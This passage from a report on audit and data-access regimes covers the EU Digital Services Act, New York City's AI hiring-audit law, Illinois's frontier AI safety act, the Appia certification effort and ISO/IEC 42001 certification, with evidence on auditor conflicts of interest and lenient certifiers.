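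The 2025 regulation addresses the privacy objection in two ways. It confirms that a reasoned request creates a legal obligation to share the data, which gives the platform a lawful basis under EU privacy law for sharing it. It also lets the coordinator require a secure processing environment with individual accounts and access logs. This protects users, but TikTok's clean room shows how a secure workspace can also obstruct research. The requirements for computing power and freedom to use standard tools are meant to prevent such obstruction under Article 40(4), but nobody has yet tested them on a real request.

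### Yearly audits under Article 37

Article 37 takes the more conventional approach of requiring every designated service to undergo an independent audit of its compliance with the Act at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor also cannot have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, or have audited it under the Act for more than ten years in a row. These rules do not remove the conflict of interest created by letting a company choose and pay its own auditor. An experiment in India has measured how much such a conflict can distort findings.

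Auditors have far stronger access rights than researchers. The company must give them all relevant data, let them onto its premises and answer their questions. If an auditor cannot examine something, its report has to explain why. This requirement is milder than the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits, because a gap in the evidence does not automatically count against the company. If the overall opinion is not positive, the company has a month to set out how it will respond to the recommendations or justify not following them.

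| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) | Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | Public data | Non-public data for one project | All data and premises relevant to compliance |
| Who selects them | Platform, applying the Act's conditions | Coordinator | The audited company |
| Who pays them | Research funders | Research funders | The audited company |
| Record so far | Patchy access; a fine and a court order against X | 49 applications by May 2026; no approvals by mid-September | Yearly reports since 2024 |

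Article 37 is the only one of the three in routine use. One reason may be that without an audit the company would break the law and the auditor would not get paid, whereas a company loses nothing if a researcher's application stalls. Companies may also find it easier to open their records to a firm they have chosen, although that choice gives others less reason to trust the audit.

The 2026 reports show that an auditor can disagree with the company that pays it. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives and put adult users' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The first negative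 rating evidently did not change the company's position, so the audit's effect depends on whether the Commission acts on it.

Most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, which they did not do in the previous year's reports. Shared guidelines make it easier to compare companies' reports. Companies also adopted the guidelines much faster than the data access procedure, probably because they can apply them without giving access to anyone new.

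The 2025 reports described generative AI as an emerging threat, while the 2026 reports cover it as standard. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70 percent of them automatically. It was unclear whether this included all the synthetic videos on the platform. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports measure companies against the Act's list of risks and do not establish whether users are safe.

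### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms at the same time, bringing the total to 28 (Law360, *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*). The DSA has no category for large AI services, and ChatGPT qualified as a search engine because it can search the web.

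A newly designated service has four months to comply, so ChatGPT's obligations begin in December 2026. From then on, researchers can ask OpenAI for public data under Article 40(12) and apply for non-public data under Article 40(4). They might request the results of A/B tests on European users, or the changelogs of the filters that block harmful answers. A study of how ChatGPT answers questions about elections or responds to minors in distress would fit the Act's list of risks.

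The word "data" is undefined, which will matter even more for ChatGPT than for social media. Article 40(4) lets researchers see what a company holds, but it does not clearly entitle them to run experiments on a model, fine-tune it or test a version that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI would almost certainly object to a request for the model's weights, citing trade secrets and security. It could also argue that the designation covers only ChatGPT's search functions, which would prevent researchers from getting access to many ordinary conversations.

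Commercial AI audit firms could not apply because applicants must be independent of commercial interests, though a nonprofit whose main work is research might qualify. OpenAI serves European users through an Irish company, so applications would join the queue at the Irish regulator. If a team applied in mid-December 2026 and the regulator kept to its limit of 80 working days, a decision would come in about April 2027. Amendments and mediation could delay the data until August.

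The audit will take longer to become public. OpenAI has to complete its first assessment of ChatGPT's systemic risks by the time its obligations begin, but doesn't have to publish it until three months after receiving the auditor's report. For the first platforms under the Act, obligations started in August 2023 and the audits appeared in November 2024. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's first audit would appear in about March 2028. The audit will cover OpenAI's compliance with the DSA for a service already on the market, so it will not replace the tests that evaluators want to run before a new model's release.

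## Laws that require AI audits: New York City and Illinois

New York City has required yearly audits of AI hiring software since July 2023, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from January 2028. Both laws create paying customers for auditors, which a voluntary standard such as AEF-1 cannot do. Neither law sets a common method for giving auditors access, so their effects will show whether demand for audits is enough to produce one.

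### New York's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor to test it each year for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day.

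The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, then divides it by the rate of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio. If 200 men and 200 women apply for a job and the tool advances 100 men and 90 women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.45, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

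American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 if it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. The theory was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would then demand fairer ones. Illinois took a more direct approach by amending its Human Rights Act, which has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

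Even with a prescribed formula, New York's audits are hard to compare. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). The formula divides each group's rate by the most successful group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits reported at least one that did. Auditors had interpreted the rules differently when choosing the comparison group. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) complicates that choice by letting auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

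Missing data caused more trouble. In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that 50 more people had applied in the example without giving their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 90 ÷ 250 = 0.36 and their impact ratio 0.72. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits and found that, in the worst case for each group, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

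### The vendor holds the data

Most employers lease their hiring tools from vendors, who control the software and much of the data an auditor needs. But the law puts duties only on employers, partly because the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. A vendor can therefore refuse to help an auditor without breaking the law, and the employer is still responsible for the audit.

The city had standardised the calculation but not auditors' access to the data it required. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts about how this worked in practice. Two of them said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept auditors from data they needed. Another called vendors' cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles to clients complying" and described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. The same auditor said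 that the city's guidance had almost nothing on how to select data, so anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave excellent results.

Under the Rules of the City of New York's *Data Requirements*, an audit can combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on other companies' records if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. An auditor can therefore examine a vendor's product once for many customers. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, probably because DCI Consulting Group had analysed the same tools from the vendor HireVue for all four. Three auditing firms produced more than half of the reports in the collection.

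Pooling data avoids much of the negotiation but makes the audits less informative. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit, and two employers may set different cut-off scores for the same tool. One auditor's arrangement with a vendor also does not give other auditors access.

Auditors who lack enough real data may use test data instead, and 16 percent of the reports did so. Some of these audits gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. An audit done this way needs no access to the tool or its data, and it reveals little or nothing about how the tool treats real people.

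### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how many employers were obeying the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit. Most of the employers in the sample were companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ in other parts of the job market.

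The study could not show that the other 95 percent were breaking the law, because the law applies only if a tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

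An employer without a public audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have kept its audit private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 companies that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

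The city had been warned about this loophole. Groves and colleagues reviewed the public comments on the city's final draft rules and found that civil society groups had often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to exempt themselves. The city kept the test, as industry commenters wanted.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fine. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, although auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many, if not most, tools on the market would fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These findings are consistent with selective publication but do not prove it, because the published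 audits may cover better tools.

### Weak enforcement and a new commissioner

New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". In that time the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which is responsible for enforcement, received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026). The number may be low partly because complaints got lost, as 75 percent of test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's account of the comptroller's report.

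The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. Requiring companies to publish audits is of limited use if the agency that checks them can't identify the problems in them.

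The law remains in force, and enforcement may be getting stricter. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division under Commissioner Sam Levine. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

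WilmerHale adds that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. A subpoena could establish whether an employer uses a covered tool, which Wright and colleagues could not find out. However, they say Local Law 144 itself gives the department no proactive investigatory powers, so employers may contest a subpoena. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither the subpoena power nor the study would give auditors a right to a vendor's data.

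### Whom the Illinois law covers

Illinois avoids New York's vendor problem by putting the duty on the company that builds the model. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It applies most heavily to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

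The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when these companies must start filing yearly disclosure statements with the state's emergency management agency. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to hire its first auditor. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

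The agency will publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements, so outsiders will know which companies must be audited, unlike in New York City. A company could still stay off the list by claiming that its models fall below the computing threshold.

The agency can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one. Only the state's attorney general can sue over the main duties, including the audit, and the maximum fine for breaching them is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a thorough audit might cost $1 million or more, so the first fine could cost no more than complying. That fine would also be less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of even the smallest company covered. Damage to a company's reputation or its chances of winning government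 contracts will probably matter more than the fine.

### What Illinois auditors may see

Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor assesses a developer's internal controls and checks whether it has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer writes its own framework and decides when a model's abilities count as dangerous, so an auditor could correctly report that a developer had fully followed a weak framework.

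The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. This is a much stronger right than any auditor has under Local Law 144, but the Act does not define "materials". The word clearly covers documents, but it is less clear whether it covers queries to a model, fine-tuning or interviews with staff. Similar vagueness about the word "data" has already caused disputes in the EU. The Act also sets no minimum time for the audit and names nobody to settle disagreements about what is necessary.

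A developer could reasonably argue that a compliance audit requires access to records but not to the model. Many of the auditor's questions will be about whether the company did what it promised, and the auditor may be able to answer them better from meeting notes or decision logs than from an experiment. But the developer must also summarise its risk assessments truthfully, and an auditor may be unable to confirm an important test result without rerunning the test. The text does not guarantee that an audit would reach even AAL-1, the lowest of the four assurance levels, at which auditors normally query several versions of a model.

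The developer may also impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The Act's examples include limiting note-taking and copying, requiring auditors to read documents on the company's premises, and setting confidentiality terms. These precautions are sensible for some records, but each developer can write its own rules, so an auditor with three clients might have to follow three different sets.

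The Act does not separately list withholding material from an auditor among the violations that carry a fine, so the attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit done without the material was not the audit the Act requires.

### Who may audit, and what the public learns

The Act defines an auditor as independent if neither the auditor nor the developer has a financial interest in the other and the auditor's fee does not depend on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the Act does not limit how many years an auditor can serve the same company or explicitly ban auditing a recent consulting client.

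Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Act does not name a standard, a professional qualification or a body to accredit auditors. In financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to an established rulebook, but frontier AI has no equivalent. An auditor might cite AEF-1 as best practice, while a developer might prefer the Frontier Model Forum's advice to share only the minimum necessary.

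New York's experience suggests that auditors will not settle such questions quickly among themselves. Groves and colleagues found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Some auditors thought they could advise a client and still audit it independently, while others disagreed. A few employers had used another department of their own company for the audit because they considered it independent enough.

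The public will learn more from Illinois's audits than from New York's impact ratios. Within 30 days of receiving an audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The report must explain any material failure to comply, name the people who did the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and the kinds of information reviewed. The developer must justify its redactions as far as security allows. But the report does not have to list what the auditor requested and did not receive, which is often the best evidence of poor access.

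The Act also takes a small step toward shared data formats by requiring developers' published summaries of their risk assessments to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". There is no common template, so each company could use different fields. Gerchick and colleagues had to build their own template to compare New York's audits, and spent hundreds of hours locating and processing the documents.

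### California, New York State and the politics of audits

Illinois is the third state, after California with SB 53 and New York State with the RAISE Act, to adopt what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three laws.

| | California | New York State | Illinois |
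|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

Levi and colleagues also list two narrower terms in New York's law, a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and a threshold of 100 casualties instead of 50. Davis Wright Tremaine, by contrast, says Illinois's law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in New York's amended version. Under either reading, a company can prepare much the same framework and reports for all three states. The states have therefore partly standardised what developers disclose, but only Illinois requires an outsider to check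 it.

According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. The bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, presented it as a bipartisan way to establish safeguards before a catastrophe, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

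In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's version of the template, while OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. These positions are weak evidence of what either company thinks about compulsory audits, because SB 53 as enacted does not require them.

Illinois accepts part of the argument for a single set of rules. Under a section called "Interoperability", the state can designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the Act. A federal rule qualifies only if it also requires substantially equivalent independent audits. "Interoperability" here refers to overlapping laws, not technical access.

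### Two predictions for 2028

One prediction is that auditors and developers will converge on a single access protocol once the Illinois audits begin. Few companies will meet the revenue and computing thresholds, and few auditors will have the required experience, so they could agree fairly easily. The audit requirement will take effect on the same day for every company that already qualifies, which reduces the risk of moving first. Because the reports must describe what the auditors reviewed, a company would find it hard to hide that it had shown its auditor much less than its rivals did.

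The opposite prediction is that each developer will set its own terms. The Act allows this, and a common protocol would save little work at first. If six developers each hired one auditor a year from a pool of three, they would need only six agreements, whereas a common standard would require nine connections, one for each developer and one for each auditor. A developer that kept the same auditor could reuse the previous year's agreement, saving more work.

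The second prediction seems more likely for the first round of audits. New York's law produced a small group of busy auditors and some pooling of data, but no common way to access vendors' records and no common format for results. Illinois has removed one obstacle by regulating the company that holds the evidence, but it leaves access to private negotiation. The reports are still likely to become somewhat more alike, because the Act lists what they must contain and auditors will probably copy the first ones the state accepts.

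That forecast could change if the attorney general treated poor access as a failure to carry out the audit, or if more states required audits and companies had to meet several states' requirements at once. The first prediction will look more likely if the earliest published reports describe similar model access, records and amounts of time at every company.

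## Certifying AI systems and the bodies that audit them

Illinois's audit law doesn't set a standard for auditors to follow or name anyone to confirm that they are qualified. Certification could provide both. A certifier is an outside body that formally states that a system or organisation meets a standard. An accreditor checks that the certifier is competent and independent. Companies can already get certified for how they manage AI, but criteria for certifying AI systems are less developed. The Appia Foundation is the largest industry effort to write these criteria.

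### The Appia Foundation's two layers

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched Appia on 17 June 2026. The launch announcement (Linux Foundation, 2026) describes Appia as a "connecting layer" between international standards, which set fairly general requirements, and the assessments that check whether a product meets them.

Appia's specifications have two layers. Requirements and Guidance covers what a company has to do, and Assessment Enablement covers how an assessor evaluates whether the company has done it. For a model that summarises medical notes, the requirements might include measuring how often its summaries contain made-up facts. The assessment layer might then specify how many notes to test, who grades the summaries and which records the company must keep.

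Nemko Digital (2026), a founding member of Appia and part of a long-established product-testing group, says the specifications must define what is being examined, who is responsible for each part, and what counts as good enough. Often it is unclear even what is being examined. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complains that people use "AI audit" to mean either a review of a company's governance or a test of whether its system treats groups differently.

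### Passing evidence from a supplier to a hospital

Appia's most distinctive idea is "evidence pass-through", which lets one company rely on evidence that another has already produced. Suppose a hospital buys software that drafts discharge letters using another company's language model:

1. The model supplier tests how often the model invents facts and how well it resists malicious instructions. An assessor checks the evidence against the relevant Appia specifications.
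2. The software vendor reuses that evidence. It tests only what it has added, such as the instructions it gives the model and the code that retrieves patients' records.
3. The hospital reuses both sets of evidence, then checks that the software works with its own records and that doctors review each letter before sending it.

Each company remains accountable for its own part. Pass-through could avoid a lot of duplicated work, because a supplier might sell one model to 20 vendors, each of which might otherwise ask for its own assessment. The supplier would also have to open its model and records to only one assessor.

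But if that assessor gets poor access, all 20 vendors and their hospitals will rely on an incomplete assessment. Appia's launch announcement and FAQ set no minimum for what an assessor can see or how long an assessment should take. An access standard such as AEF-1 could set those minimums.

Evidence also doesn't always remain valid further down the chain. A model that rarely invents facts in short English documents may do so more often in long Spanish ones. If the vendor fine-tunes the model, or the supplier updates it, the original results may no longer apply. A useful certificate would therefore have to identify the model version, the test conditions and the changes that would require recertification.

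### Who writes the criteria

Appia's members write the specifications. The Appia Foundation divides the 13 initial members by their role in the market:

| Role | Initial members |
|---|---|
| Use AI in their products or operations | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens |
| Supply models, platforms or computing | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Test, assess or certify AI | Naaia, Nemko |
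| Insure AI | Armilla AI |

Anthropic, Meta and Amazon were not among them, and neither were METR, Apollo Research or any government institute. Hospitals, patients and job applicants had no representatives either. Appia plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, which would give them less influence than a vote.

According to a trade-press report, *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework*, a large vendor working alone would probably have written a self-interested framework, whereas the Linux Foundation offers rivals a neutral venue. Neutral hosting stops one company from controlling the framework, but it protects less against interests that the members share. Ten of the 13 members build or use AI systems that an assessor might examine, and the other three sell services to such companies.

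The six companies that use AI are a partial counterweight. Siemens, for example, has good reason to want thorough evidence about a model it buys, but less reason to want strict criteria for the parts of a product it builds itself.

The developers' influence depends on Appia's voting rules. Appia belongs to the Joint Development Foundation, a Linux Foundation subsidiary that supplies ready-made legal agreements for standards projects. According to the Joint Development Foundation's *FAQ*, projects use these agreements unchanged, so another project's charter is a reasonable guide to Appia's rules, though some options vary.

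The Joint Development Foundation's *Membership Agreement* for a mapping project sets three membership tiers. Contributors can join only selected working groups and cannot vote. General members can join every working group, and steering members can also sit on the committee that gives each specification final approval. The working groups and the committee try to reach consensus. If they can't, a decision needs three-quarters of the eligible votes.

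Under that rule, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could together block a specification on any steering committee of up to 11 voting members, if all three had seats. They could pass one alone only if the committee had four members or fewer. If all 13 initial members had seats, blocking would take four votes. The developers could therefore influence specifications mainly by preventing strict criteria. Outsiders might not learn of this, because the mapping project's charter prohibits members from making working-group discussions public without approval.

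Developers' participation also has advantages, because they know how their models fail and what evidence they can realistically produce, and a standard written without them might go unused. Appia could keep that expertise and reduce the risk of capture by giving votes to evaluators and public-interest groups and by publishing the reasons for each change to a draft.

### Intellectual property and progress so far

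Appia says anyone may use its specifications free of charge. But some of them will refer to standards from bodies such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which sells many of its documents. A free specification also doesn't guarantee free use of the patents needed to follow it. Each working group in a Joint Development Foundation project chooses its copyright and patent terms from a set of options. One option requires members to license the necessary patents without royalties, but lets them exclude specific patents before the group adopts the final text.

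The menu saves time because nobody can negotiate the wording. *The Organizational Landscape*, a guide for standards lawyers, estimates that founders of a standards group otherwise spend three to nine months negotiating agreements that end up much the same. Evaluators and developers could try a similar contract for audit access, with a few fixed options for liability, publication and security. It would leave less to negotiate than the custom agreements they use today.

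Appia published a white paper at its launch, and its FAQ says the specifications are being drafted. Nemko Digital's launch-day roadmap scheduled the full white paper and detailed specifications for August 2026. The members have endorsed the project, but implementing it would require an assessor to use a finished specification on a real system. Finishing a specification need not take long. LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Standards & Community Specifications* says that C2PA, a standard for recording where digital content came from, went from launch to its first published version in less than a year. The Joint Development Foundation can also submit specifications to ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, for adoption as international standards.

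### Who checks the certifier

A hospital that sees a certificate has to decide whether to trust the company that issued it. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Accreditation is the first piece of infrastructure Brown would build.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation controls its AI. ISO writes standards but doesn't certify organisations. A separate certification body audits the organisation, and an accreditor audits the certification body by reviewing its files, testing its staff's competence and watching some of its audits. National accreditors also review one another so that a certificate issued in one country can be trusted in others.

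Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had certified it against ISO/IEC 42001. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American accreditor, had accredited Schellman.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 already set general rules for certifiers that audit management systems, and in July 2025 ISO (2025) added requirements specific to AI in ISO/IEC 42006. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that this new market needed specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff. According to ISO, the draft's aims included letting accreditors judge certifiers consistently and making certificates comparable.

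This chain defines who counts as a fit auditor, which AEF-1 and the access levels do not specify. However, its criteria are for people who audit management systems, so a firm could meet ISO/IEC 42006 without employing anyone who could find a hidden backdoor in a model.

The general rules also restrict conflicts of interest. A certifier that has advised a client on its management system normally has to wait two years before certifying it. Companies in this market often do both. Nemko Digital, for instance, helps write Appia's criteria and sells services that prepare clients for audits. Accreditation can keep advising and certifying apart for any one client, but it doesn't stop a firm from favouring criteria that create more business.

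### A certificate without a model test

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit normally has two stages. The auditor first reviews documents, such as the company's AI policy, risk assessments and list of chosen controls. The auditor then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its documented procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check every year.

This process covers testing indirectly, by requiring the company to decide how to test its AI systems and to keep evidence that it did so. Suppose the company decides that a chatbot may give wrong advice in no more than 5 percent of test cases. It tests the chatbot every month, finds an error rate of 4 percent and records the result. The auditor can confirm all of this from the records without asking the chatbot any questions.

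ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI and sets no maximum error rate. A company that set its own limit of 5 percent could still pass if the error rate rose to 8 percent and it investigated and corrected the problem. The auditor might question the limit if the company had plainly failed to justify it.

Auditors get access to documents, records and staff, which many model evaluations don't include, but they are not guaranteed black-box or white-box access to the model. Anthropic's certificate is therefore evidence that the company had a working system for managing AI risks, but not that Claude lacked a particular dangerous ability. A buyer who wanted to know whether Claude had such an ability would also need a model evaluation.

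### Why companies seek certificates

A customer that buys only from certified suppliers can make certification worthwhile for a developer even if no rival gets certified. Some evidence from other industries suggests that customers reward certification. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that those certified to ISO 9001, a quality-management standard, later had faster growth in sales and employment than similar uncertified companies. Matching similar companies doesn't rule out that those already expecting to grow were more likely to seek certification.

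Public buyers can have a particularly strong effect on adoption. *The Organizational Landscape* notes that trade agreements favor international standards over national ones in government procurement. That gives Appia's members a reason to take their specifications to ISO.

Insurers could reward certification with lower premiums. *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* (Dawson, 2026) cites Underwriters Laboratories as the model. Fire insurers helped establish it in 1894, and its mark showed that an electrical product met recognised safety expectations. Armilla sells AI insurance, so it would benefit from such a system, but it would also lose money if it relied on worthless certificates.

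An insurer setting a premium needs to know how likely each failure is and how much it would cost. Dawson argues that neither a governance policy nor a benchmark score can establish this, which implies that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone would be of limited use. Suppose an insurer believes a vendor has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, for an expected annual loss of $100,000. If an audit shows the chance is only 0.5 percent, the expected loss falls to $25,000, and the insurer could cut the annual premium by up to $75,000.

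That saving would not cover a limited audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost at least $300,000. But if 20 vendors split the cost of one audit of the model they all use, each would pay $15,000. Pass-through could therefore make insurance a much stronger incentive, provided the audit reduces uncertainty about the vendors' own products.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Conformity Assessment under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that companies following harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the Act's corresponding requirements. This presumption applies when European standards bodies develop a standard at the European Commission's request and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Conformity with an Appia specification does not by itself create the presumption, and the foundation describes it as "a technical result, not a legal status".

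A legal presumption of compliance doesn't always lead to an outside audit. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring, the provider assesses its own system. A provider of a biometric system can choose self-assessment if it fully applies harmonised standards, but otherwise must use an outside body. Standards can therefore reduce third-party access as well as promote it.

### Lenient certifiers and paper checks

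When several certifiers compete, a company can choose the most lenient one. Sullivan told Fathom that a "pay-for-play business" will always appear less impartial. The Gujarat experiment tested whether changing how auditors are paid makes them more honest.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found signs of such shopping in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, a study of 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more local competitors passed considerably more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The comparison with AI isn't exact, because price limits left garages fewer legitimate ways to compete, whereas AI certifiers can compete on price. But AI certifiers also have far more room for judgment than garages, which test cars against fixed emissions limits.

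Weak certification may also attract untrustworthy applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2011) found that websites with a seal from the privacy certifier TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. An easily obtained seal is most useful to companies that customers would otherwise doubt. BBBOnline, a rival programme with somewhat stricter requirements, did better, which suggests that the criteria for certification matter, as well as whether a site is certified.

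Document checks can miss deliberate fraud. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test the implants or examine the company's business records, though they had to act on signs of a problem. EU medical device rules adopted that year require surprise audits at least once every five years. An equivalent for AI would let an auditor choose a model version and run its own tests without warning.

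Management certificates can still do some good. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, improved compliance with pollution law. Like ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 14001 tells organisations how to manage a problem without setting a limit on the harm. But government inspectors also checked those facilities against legal limits. AI developers face few comparable limits, so the same kind of certificate may achieve less.

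### State-licensed verifiers

Some reformers want governments to decide which AI risks should be controlled and to license private "independent verification organisations" to check whether developers control them. Each organisation would devise its own tests, and the government could revoke its licence if it did poor work. Developers would take part voluntarily in return for some legal protection.

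California's SB 813, an early proposal introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems and given developers of certified systems a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. It did not become law that year. In 2026, Illinois instead required audits without licensing the auditors. Researchers were still working on the basic design of such bodies in November 2026, when *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* appeared.

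Licensing is appealing because specialist verifiers can update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law, while a public authority can still remove bad verifiers. Legal protection would also give developers a reason to open their models to a verifier before any law required it.

However, that protection makes certifier shopping more harmful. A lenient certificate ordinarily misleads customers, but one that also blocks a lawsuit could leave an injured person without compensation. A safer version would let courts set the protection aside if the developer had withheld evidence or the verifier had been careless. The state would also need staff who could repeat some of the verifiers' tests, since an agency that saw only their paperwork would struggle to tell which licences to revoke.

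## Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment and proposals for AI

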